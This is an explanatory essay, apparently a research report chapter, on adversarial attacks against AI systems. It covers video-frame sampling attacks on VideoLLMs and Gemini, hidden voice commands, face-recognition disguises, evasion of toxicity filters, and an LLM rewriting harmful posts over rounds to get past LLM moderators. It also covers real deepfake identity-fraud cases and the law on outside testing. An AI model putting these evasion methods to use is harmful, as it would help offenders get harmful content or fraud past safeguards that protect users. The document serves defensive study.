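Many existing defences clean an image before a model analyses it, for example by removing noise or suspicious patches. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues tested 11 of them in September 2026. They combined each defence with five models, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content, for a total of 825 combinations. They tested each combination on 100 videos that had fooled the model without a defence.

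In most combinations, the defence helped the model detect fewer than 10% of these videos, and often none. If the sampler has skipped a scene, cleaning the remaining frames cannot restore it. But the defences did even worse when the harmful clip was present in every frame, with average detection of 3.0%, compared with 4.9% for attacks that tried to keep the clip out of the sample. When the clip is in every frame, it is an ordinary picture with no computed pattern to remove, and cleaning may even blur it.

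One defence, VideoPure, was built for video and uses the movement between frames, but it did no better, at 3.4% on average. The models received 32 frames from each video, so neighbouring frames could be several seconds apart, and VideoPure had no continuous movement to use.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. The two best models detected about 8% of the videos on average, and the worst detected 0.1%. Pornography was easier to detect than violence or crime, probably because a single frame is often enough to recognise it, whereas a blow may look like play without the frames before and after it.

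Zhu and colleagues also reduced or switched off token merging, using two of the defences and the attacks that put a clip in every frame, and detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. Merging therefore discards useful evidence, but it cannot be the main cause of every failure, because the models still missed 89% of the videos. The detection figures come only from harmful videos, so they do not show whether the changes would cause more false alarms.

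### Could the 2017 attack work again?

The service that Hosseini and colleagues attacked still exists, and in July 2026 Google Cloud still described its frame labels as based on one frame per second. Google Cloud's *Shot change detection* says that shots are detected by looking for abrupt changes between visually different frames, the kind of change the researchers hid by smoothing. Neither description is detailed enough to tell whether the attacks still work.

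Google's Gemini models also sample one frame per second by default. In its September 2026 documentation, Google warns that this may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes. A scene that lasts at least a second should supply at least one frame, so sampling can't skip a four-second clip, as it can when a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video. It would still miss a half-second scene about half the time.

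The 2017 attack depends mainly on the attacker being able to predict which frames the system samples. Google does not specify which frame of each second Gemini receives. If the choice is fixed, a test like the one with the building and the car could reveal it, and an attacker could again show the model pictures that viewers barely see. The attack might have less effect, however, because a language model can mention both the animals and the car, or point out that they do not belong together. Gemini also processes the soundtrack, which the 2017 service ignored, so a narrator talking about animals would provide evidence against labelling the video as a car.

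Developers can set a higher rate, and Google allows up to 24 frames per second, which would include nearly every frame of a typical film. The number of tokens rises in proportion. At Gemini's lower image resolution, a frame takes 66 tokens, so an hour of video at 24 frames per second would take 5.7 million, well over the one million that many models accept. The lower resolution also limits how much detail reaches the model. If the tokens were spread evenly over the picture, a clip in the corner covering 4% of it would get fewer than three of the 66, compared with about ten of the 258 at higher resolution.

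In September 2026, Google introduced a mode in which the model selects which parts of a video to inspect and how closely. Doshi and Lučić (2026) present it in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* as a way to find split-second changes that are easily missed at one frame per second, and announce plans to use it in the Gemini app and for questions about YouTube videos. An attacker could no longer rely on frames being sampled on a fixed schedule. However, the mode saves up to 88% of the tokens by loading only what is needed to answer the question, so it may leave much of a long video unexamined. The model can also use the transcript to select which parts to inspect, so an uploader who controls the soundtrack can influence the selection.

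## What do the attacks on the four kinds of system have in common?

In every attack described so far, the system's output differs from how people interpret the same sound, face, comment or video. The table compares the original experiments of 2016 and 2017.

| | Voice assistant | Face recognition | Toxicity detector | Video labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people perceive | Noise | A person in colourful glasses | A misspelled insult | A film about animals |
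| What the model receives | Sound features close to those of a command | A cropped face with a computed pattern around the eyes | Probably an unknown word in place of the insult | One frame per second, each showing a car |
| Attacker's access | Black-box on phones, white-box on Sphinx | White-box for worn glasses, black-box with scores on Face++ | Black-box with scores | Black-box with labels and scores |
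| What must stay hidden, and from whom | The command, from the owner | The disguise, from any guard | The insult, from the detector only | The inserted picture, from viewers |
| Physical or digital test | Physical, through a loudspeaker | Physical for worn glasses, digital on Face++ | Digital | Digital |

Only the voice experiment on phones combined black-box access with a physical test.

### Opposite demands on the human audience

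A hidden voice command has to be unintelligible to people, so the distorted "Call 911" was useless because nearly everyone understood it. An abusive comment has to be understood by its readers, and some paraphrased comments that got past Perspective failed because they were no longer hateful.

This difference probably helps the defender of a comment section. An abusive comment has to stay close to readable text, so software can try to restore the spelling a reader would infer. Someone attacking a voice assistant can use any sound the recogniser accepts, including sounds that mean nothing to people.

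Attacks through a microphone or camera also have to work despite distortion on the way to the sensor, whereas a comment reaches the detector exactly as the attacker typed it. Yuxuan Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compare these distortions in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Sound weakens with distance, echoes off walls and mixes with other noise, while a picture changes with distance, angle and lighting. In both fields, attackers usually compensate by computing an alteration that works on average over many simulated conditions.

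Attacks on speech also require more computation. A simple network for handwritten digits takes in 784 pixels and assigns one of ten labels. The Kaldi recogniser takes in 8,000 numbers for each second of sound and scores 8,629 possible speech sounds, and the attacker needs it to transcribe a whole phrase as intended.

### Does the model receive what people perceive?

One proposed common cause is that the model receives something different from what people perceive. A simple way to check is to imagine giving a person the model's input. Someone who saw only the sampled frames of the animal film would say the film was about a car. Someone who listened to the microphone's output during an ultrasonic attack would hear the command. In both cases, the discrepancy arises before the model processes the input.

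Attacks of this kind tend to work on many products. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) compared published attacks on speech systems. Those that exploited the signal processing before the model needed fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds of preparation, and one of them worked on 12 systems. Attacks that estimated the model's gradient through queries needed hundreds of thousands. The difference arises because many recognisers use similar signal processing methods designed by human experts, whereas each model learns its own parameters.

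Images have a similar weakness. Software often shrinks a picture to the size a model accepts, and an attacker can choose the pixels so that the smaller version shows something else. As Yuxuan Chen and colleagues point out, the attack works whatever the model has learned. In 2021 they knew of no equivalent attack on speech, but thought one was feasible because speech recognisers also discard part of a recording when they lower its sampling rate.

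The explanation does not fit the glasses, because a guard looking at the camera's picture would see the same coloured frames as the model receives. The guard would conclude that a man was wearing odd glasses, not that he was Milla Jovovich. It also doesn't fit prompt injection, because that attack does not depend on mishearing. It partly fits misspelled comments, because the reader and the detector start with the same characters, but a detector that looks up whole words discards the resemblance between "idiiot" and "idiot".

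### How much does the attacker need feedback?

Free and detailed feedback made some attacks easier. Perspective's demonstration site showed a score for every attempted spelling, and Face++ returned enough information for attackers to impersonate someone after an average of 25 to 134 queries. But AudioHijack worked on commercial agents with recordings computed entirely on open models, and later work suggests that attackers often need no feedback from the target.

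Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, list one earlier attack on speech that took about 300,000 queries and another, Devil's Whisper, that took about 1,500, while their attack uses none. They generate a synthetic recording of the command, make it as quiet as they can while it still works, and add it to a song. They then adjust the added sound using four open recognisers of different designs. All ten commands they tried worked when submitted as audio files to four online services, including Microsoft's and OpenAI's, and when played over the air to Siri and Alexa.

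The over-the-air result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the loudspeaker was only about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office. The researchers made ten recordings per command, played each up to three times, and counted the command as successful if any recording worked. On average, 6.6 of the ten did. An attacker without feedback would not know which ones worked, but could play them all. After hearing the commands twice, listeners identified 4% of them through a laptop's speakers and 23% through headphones.

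Feedback also adds little to some attacks on language models that accept pictures. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares images prepared by querying the target with images prepared by querying an open model, Qwen3-VL:

| Target | Success with queries to the target | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 64% |

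Hiding scores would therefore do little against an attacker who can compute on open models, but it would still hinder someone trying out spellings by hand.

### Is the behaviour repeatable, or shared with other models?

The attack on Google's video service depended on repeatable behaviour, because the attacker had to know in advance which frames the service would sample. Repeatability matters less when the attacker wears glasses to fool face recognition, because every photograph of the wearer is slightly different and the attack has to work despite those differences anyway.

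A product's behavior may also change over time. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) says that providers change cloud vision services without properly telling developers. When Fang and colleagues tried the older KENKU attack on Alibaba's speech service, it failed for every command, and they suspect an update was responsible.

An attack developed on one model can transfer to another because the models share some behaviour. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, researchers altered 200 photographs using various surrogate models and algorithms, then sent them to image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. On average, the services failed to correctly label between 6% and 23% of the altered images. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the companies, because they tested only ten kinds of object and had to match each service's labels by hand.

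*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports larger effects on four Chinese services. On average, the services labelled 60% of unaltered images correctly, but only 23% after an attack published in 2023, and the paper's own method lowered accuracy further. Tencent and Baidu labelled fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly, so the attacks did not cause all of the errors.

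Two surveys reached opposite conclusions about speech. Abdullah and colleagues trained several copies of DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, and computed more than 250,000 altered recordings to make one copy transcribe a chosen phrase. None worked on any other copy, even when the copies had the same design, training data and random starting point, because small, unpredictable differences in the graphics processors' calculations were enough to make the trained models differ. When the chosen phrase was the one the model already ranked second most likely, only 6.5% of the faint alterations and 40% of the strong ones transferred.

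Yuxuan Chen and colleagues used a similar method but made the alterations more robust to noise. They then took the recordings that fooled one version of DeepSpeech and tried them on two later versions and on Microsoft's commercial service.

| Phrase | Later DeepSpeech version (0.2.0) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my car" | 140 of 141 | 120 of 141 |
| "How is the weather" | 13 of 78 | 75 of 78 |
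| "Open the front door" | 10 of 59 | 13 of 59 |
| "Open the website" | 0 of 69 | 30 of 69 |
| "Turn off the light" | 0 of 92 | 87 of 92 |

For most phrases, the recordings worked better on a rival company's product than on a close relative of the model they were made for, so similarity between models can't be the whole explanation. The alterations were also strong, with up to two fifths of the power of the original sound. Yuxuan Chen and colleagues think the earlier recordings failed because they contained only weak features of the chosen phrase.

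If so, the recognisers may share an ability rather than a flaw. A sound that contains faint but real features of "turn off the light" should work on any recogniser good enough to pick them up. This would also explain why the attack by Fang and colleagues transferred so well, since it starts from synthetic speech of the whole command, and why they seemed to find more accurate recognisers easier to attack.

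Results from 2026 still conflict on how well attacks transfer between speech recognisers. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes transfer as highly dependent on architecture. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), alterations computed on one family of recognisers succeeded less than 9% of the time on a small version of Whisper, which has a different design. Liao and colleagues, however, used the small Whisper as a surrogate and caused errors in recognisers of other designs. They did this by altering features of the speech and rebuilding the sound from them. People transcribing the rebuilt speech got only about 5% of words wrong. This attack only has to cause mistakes, which is easier than producing a chosen command.

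In the largest comparison, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 detectors against one another, making 3,540 pairs for each attack. Attacks transferred more often between detectors that shared a basic network or training data, but which of these mattered more depended on the attack. A detector that resisted images made on one surrogate could still fail on images made on another. This is a good reason not to treat the 250,000 failed recordings as proof that speech attacks don't transfer, because they came from only two attack methods and one recogniser design.

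### Accuracy on honest inputs

Developers usually measure accuracy on inputs from people who are not trying to fool the system. Before attacking Google's video service, Hosseini and colleagues found that its labels were highly accurate on ordinary videos. Accuracy was also a poor guide to security in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, where the four services had similar accuracy on unaltered images but differed in how often the attacks succeeded.

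This explanation fits all four original attacks, but it explains why the weaknesses went unnoticed, not why they existed. Broader tests would have revealed some of them without any attacker. Perspective gave high toxicity scores to "not an idiot", and *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that rotating a photograph, which users often do by accident, could change its labels.

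Even testing with attackers is not enough if they use the wrong methods. One German liveness service had passed laboratory tests with presentation attacks but accepted most deepfakes.

### When crude changes beat computed ones

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) fooled Google's image-labelling service without computing anything about its model. They set a random 5% of a picture's colour values to the minimum or maximum, then raised the share in steps of 5 percentage points until none of the original labels remained. For 100 ordinary pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, or about three attempts per picture. The service labelled a teapot "Biology" and an aeroplane "Bird", although people could still recognise both. In a test on 40 portraits, it stopped detecting faces at an average of 23.8% noise.

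*Transfer Attacks Revisited* contains a similar result. The researchers raised or lowered every colour value at random by a fixed amount, and repeated this up to 1,000 times until the picture fooled a surrogate. They used no gradient, but the services misclassified these pictures more often than those from the average computed attack:

| Service | Average of computed attacks | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
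| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

Among the computed attacks, one that followed the surrogate's gradient for a single step beat one that searched carefully for a small change by 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a careful search exploits details of the surrogate that other models don't share. But the single-step attack also made larger changes. The combined size of a change correlated strongly with its success (above 0.8), so the comparison partly shows that large changes work better than small ones. The larger size may not matter to an attacker. Laboratory attacks keep changes small so that people won't notice them, but someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter only needs viewers to recognise it.

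Crude changes are much less useful when the attacker needs a particular result or can alter only a small part of the input. Random noise can stop a service from recognising an animal, but it is unlikely to produce the label "Audi". A plain grey rectangle on the forehead hardly ever fooled the ArcFace model, whereas a computed patch usually did.

These results suggest that the fault does not lie in the model alone. Google's video service resisted the researchers' adversarial examples but was misled by their inserted pictures, which would mislead a better model just as easily. If the model alone were at fault, changes computed for a model should be the most effective attack, and a better model should be the remedy.

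The noise test is less clear-cut. A person who sees the same noisy pixels still recognises the teapot, so the model does make a mistake. But when Hosseini and colleagues filtered the noisy pictures first, the service returned mostly the original labels, with no change to the model. They did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it. The case for blaming the model is strongest with the glasses, because the camera captures the face correctly and the computed pattern still misleads the network that compares it.

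## Do real offenders use such methods?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, to find out whether they would work. An offender has other aims and a limited budget, so a method that works in a paper may never be worth using. Courts and police have documented many cases of criminals defeating face checks with manipulated pictures and video, and people often disguise forbidden text and images. But there appears to be no public case of an offender computing an alteration to fool a model, as researchers did for the coloured glasses.

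### The sceptical case

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that offenders have little need to do so. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. The idea grew out of a seminar in July 2022, which opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning. When asked whether they secured their systems, some replied "Why do so?" Participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess".

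Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

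This sample may leave out the most successful attacks. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that a detector of this kind blocks pages with a high score, passes pages with a low one and sends those in between to human analysts. A page altered well enough to get a low score would never reach the analysts, so a study of their queue would miss it.

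Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which change helped, or even that a model was involved.

Relying on experience can also take fewer resources than relying on computation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But among the top four teams, the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Query counts therefore leave out the time spent on each attack, which matters to a criminal.

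Nasr and colleagues, who used gradients to fool Gmail's file-type model, reply that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best. Whether offenders search systematically therefore matters more than whether they use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues as its source, so it adds no separate evidence.

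### Posts that escaped moderation

Offenders do adapt their text to filters. For *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each had escaped moderation until a user reported it. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, used a language model to select posts that showed deliberate evasion, and moderation experts then checked the selection.

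About a fifth of the posts were abusive. The rest were pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, or advertisements that lured readers elsewhere. The writers replaced characters with others that sound the same, split characters into their parts, inserted symbols or used coded expressions. These tricks can be found without computing gradients, and they resemble "idiiot" and "st.upid" from the 2017 tests on Perspective, adapted to Chinese writing.

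Jian and colleagues gave the posts to seven leading language models acting as moderators. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's verdicts and reasons to improve its strategy. A rewrite counted as a success only if it got past the moderator and a model judged that its harmful meaning was still recognisable.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites, all posts | Successful rewrites, abusive posts |
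|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The first column is the best evidence about real offenders, because it covers posts that people wrote and published. On average, the models caught more than 60% of posts that had got past the platforms' own moderation. But the test included no harmless posts, so a model could have scored well by flagging too much. The instructions may have reduced flagging, at least for advertising, where the models were to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient.

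The other columns show what offenders could do with a good rewriting tool. For one group of posts promoting gambling sites, the moderators missed none of the originals but 86% of the rewrites. Results varied widely by tool. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's rewrites succeeded 73.0% of the time, but those of the smaller Qwen3-32B only 39.9%, hardly better than the original writers' 37.1%. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12.3% of the time, mainly because it refused, wrote harmless versions or added warnings.

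An ordinary user would also get less help than the rewriting model did, because platforms seldom fully explain why they block a post. However, an attacker could develop rewrites using one moderator and then use them on another. When Jian and colleagues tried this with three of the models, 49% to 55% of the rewrites succeeded.

The success rates do not appear to be inflated. Jian and colleagues had people read 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. The readers judged 44 of the 272 counted successes harmless, but 128 of the 166 counted failures harmful.

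The collection cannot show how common evasion is, because the researchers chose only posts that contained it and limited how many similar ones they included. It also leaves out posts that no reader reported.

### Face checks in court

Criminals were defeating face checks by 2018. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors in Shanghai described a group that bought high-definition photographs on the black market and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. A modified phone then sent the video to a government identity service instead of the camera's image. This let the group's shell company issue false tax invoices.

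The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan (about US$76 million), which is not the group's profit. Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that two people went to prison and were fined up to 70,000 yuan.

The evidence for a Chinese bank case from 2019 is much weaker. Wang, Luo and Lau mention in their conference slides that two young men defeated a local bank's face recognition and created 76 fake accounts, but they don't name the bank or explain the method.

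A more recent case comes from the Netherlands, where the bank ABN AMRO asks new customers for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that a man passed this check with doctored images of his own face. He found some of the identity documents on social media and got others by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking interested people for a copy of their ID.

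In June 2026, an Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto's vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). Reports of the verdict put the number of accounts at 47. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) adds that some were used for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which callers pose as bank staff. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* describes the later arrest of a second suspect in what appears to be the same case. The bank in that report went to the police in May 2025, after its investigation found an account opened with a false identity document.

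Chinese courts have also convicted people who broke into existing accounts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1163* records the October 2024 conviction of a man in Nanjing who used face-swapping software against a financial platform. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) reports that he had bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, got into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan. He received four and a half years in prison.

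In Changsha, a man named Wu used AI-generated face videos and authentication codes to reset victims' payment passwords, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*. The videos would not have been enough without the codes. The court sentenced him to one year and ten months.

Police described similar methods in 2026, though no court has tested these accounts. In August, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate people, 30 in all, and obtain digital certificates, which people can use to sign legal documents. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he used deepfakes during live video checks and a custom lighting rig to imitate the security features of real identity documents. The face-changing software failed for a moment and showed his own face to the camera.

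A program wrote the following two incident summaries from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, using news reports, so their details are less reliable. *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 face videos for fraudsters. If that figure is right, some offenders now produce such videos as a service. *AI-Manipulated Images Used to Bypass Facial Recognition in Bank Fraud Scheme* (2026) reports arrests in Japan over bank accounts and loans obtained with altered faces.

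Large sums in such reports need careful reading. *AI Deepfakes Merged Scammers Faces On Stolen Identities*, a post on the trade blog Frank on Fraud, describes the arrest of eight people in Hong Kong who allegedly merged their own faces with the pictures on stolen identity cards. Its figure of nearly $200 million covers all 503 people arrested in a wider crackdown, not just these eight.

The offenders in these accounts used software that makes one person look like another, and in Shanghai they also replaced the camera feed. These methods are close to those that Li and colleagues tested on commercial liveness services. None of the accounts mentions glasses, patches or a pattern computed to fool a particular model.

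### Voices from the television

The best-known remote triggering of home assistants came from ordinary speech on television, not hidden commands. In January 2017, a presenter in San Diego repeated a story about a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa. Viewers complained that their own Echo speakers had then tried to order one.

That was an accident, but Burger King did it on purpose in April 2017. An actor in a short advertisement asked Google's assistant what a Whopper burger was, and Google Home speakers near the television began reading out the Wikipedia entry. The Verge reported that the speakers stopped reacting to the advertisement within about three hours, though they still answered when a person asked the same question. Google had probably blocked the recording rather than the words. Burger King then broadcast altered versions that worked again.

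Anyone in the room could hear and understand these commands. There appears to be no documented case of a criminal using a hidden command, whether in distorted speech, ultrasound, laser light or music. One likely reason is that most such attacks require equipment near the victim's device or in clear view of it, while a fraudster can telephone a victim anywhere. A command in a broadcast or an online video would reach more people, but the attacker would still need a way to profit from what the listeners' voice assistants did.

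### Re-uploads, advertisements and copyright

People who spread forbidden videos also rely on simple edits. In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload. About one in five of these copies therefore got past the upload check.

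Facebook found more than 800 visibly different versions. It attributed some to people who kept editing the video to defeat detection, but others came from people who had filmed a screen or shared a shortened clip. The figures mix deliberate evasion with ordinary copying, and they cover only the copies that Facebook found. Facebook's system looked for matches to a known video, which is a different task from the labelling that Hosseini and colleagues attacked.

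*Stealthy Porn* (2019), a study of illicit advertising, provides clearer evidence of intent. It collected thousands of pornographic promotional images from social media. Advertisers had altered them to get past automatic filters by adding noise, blurring or rotating the picture, or covering parts of it. These are adversarial examples, but the advertisers could make them with ordinary editing software. The crude noise that Hosseini and colleagues used against Google's image-labelling service in 2017 was therefore closer to real practice than most computed attacks.

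Copyright matching gives uploaders a strong motive to go further. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2020), Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein built a surrogate of a music-matching system and used its gradient to alter songs. The altered songs fooled YouTube's Content ID and another commercial service, AudioTag. An uploader could have used this method, but the people who did were researchers.

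### How much does the lack of reports prove?

Attacks that nobody notices go unreported. The owner of a voice assistant might find an unexplained entry in its history, and a moderator who sees a noisy picture cannot easily tell whether a program computed the noise. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and call for forensic methods to identify adversarial examples. They write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

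Some of the known cases came to light only because something went wrong, as when the Spanish suspect's software failed, so more competent offenders may still be at work. But poor detection is a weaker explanation for the lack of reported cases where money disappears, because victims complain and investigators try to reconstruct what happened. In the face cases, investigators could often describe the method, which was a deepfake or an edited photograph. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against the use of published attacks on face checks than on voice assistants, where an owner may never suspect an attack.

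The other reply to the sceptics is that published methods become easier to use once someone packages them as tools, because buyers no longer need to understand them. Wang, Luo and Lau found black-market sellers offering identity photographs for $5 a set, software and lessons for animating faces for $300, and a phone prepared for feed injection for $250. A beginner could buy all three for $555. The rewriting model in EvoHarmBench also automates work that once took a person time and knowledge of the filter.

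However, criminals sometimes exploit a weakness before researchers publish systematic tests of it. The Shanghai group was operating in 2018, four years before Li and colleagues published the first systematic test of commercial liveness services.

Even rare attacks can justify a defence if each one is expensive. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for models hardened against adversarial examples, because such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, hardening breaks even when:

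> z = A · p

Here A is the normal model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by hardening. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the company can accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points in accuracy. This excludes training, which can require more than 1,000 times as much computation.

The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs 100 times as much, the full equation from Raff and colleagues allows a loss of about 48 points. They accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the lender's reach. A bank's face check involves a similar imbalance, because a genuine customer can usually retake a selfie, while a fraudster can use one falsely opened account against many victims.

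## May outsiders test these systems, and how long do their findings stay true?

Most of the published evidence about these systems comes from researchers who had no more access than an ordinary customer. Whether they can publish it depends on both the law and the companies they test. The companies can also change or withdraw a system afterwards, so a correct finding may soon be out of date.

### Demonstrations, interfaces and devices

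In 2017, anyone could type a sentence into Perspective's public demonstration site. But such a site may use a different version or different settings from the product, and it leaves out whatever a customer adds, such as human moderators.

Testers can send thousands of automatic queries through a programming interface. Face++ offered a free monthly allowance, while Amazon charges for each image. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective's interface was free, but researchers had to apply for access and Jigsaw's criteria for accepting them were unclear. An interface gives access only to the model or service, not to the finished app that a bank or phone maker builds around it.

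Researchers can buy a phone or smart speaker and test the complete product, including its microphone or camera. These tests are slow, which is one reason so many have only a few dozen trials.

### What US law allows

Companies can restrict testing in their terms of service. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter researchers if companies read them broadly. An attack that takes a thousand queries needs automation, and a company might regard training a surrogate model on its system's outputs as reverse engineering.

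The main criminal risk in the United States comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In May 2022, the Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy, *9-48.000*, sets three conditions. Researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

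Under the same policy, prosecutors will not bring a case just because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. They look for a barrier in the software, such as the separation between user accounts. A researcher who sends altered comments from their own account is therefore much safer than one who enters a stranger's account. But if the company withdraws its permission in a clear cease-and-desist letter, the Department of Justice considers the researcher unauthorised from then on, and only the good-faith clause still protects them.

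This protection is limited because the policy guides federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. It also does not affect civil suits under the same law, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes, so a company can still sue.

The policy also covers only security research. Getting past a bank's face check clearly exposes a security flaw, but it's less clear that the policy protects someone who tests whether a toxicity detector wrongly flags posts by minorities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing protections may not extend to research on toxicity, discrimination or inaccuracy.

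Copyright law creates a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions, and security research has one. In October 2024, the Librarian refused another for research on the trustworthiness of AI, although the NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency, supported it.

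The Copyright Office's reasons for the refusal help researchers more than the refusal hurts them. The office believes Section 1201 does not cover prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around query rate limits. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the office attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms, not to Section 1201. If a company threatens a researcher under this section, the researcher can cite the office's view. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks that breaking encryption for non-security AI research probably remains illegal.

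The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. It has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

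None of this protects a researcher from another country's laws. In August 2026, Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, called for reform of German computer-crime law. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) also count trade-secret and copyright law among the rules that affect people who look for flaws.

### Permission from the company

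A company can remove much of the uncertainty by declaring a safe harbour in advance, which states that it considers good-faith research authorised and will not take legal action over it. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, has offered a standard text for ordinary security research since 2022, and in January 2026 it introduced another for testing AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). Each text protects researchers only from legal action by companies that adopt it.

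A promise not to sue may not be enough, since a company can stop a study by closing the researcher's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that safe harbours also bar companies from suspending accounts over legitimate testing. Companies could promise this by contract without waiting for a new law. Researchers would have to report flaws responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information.

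Some companies now also accept reports of a wider range of flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) started a public programme for reports of abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. An attack that makes an assistant misuse its tools could be worth reporting there even if nobody has broken into a computer.

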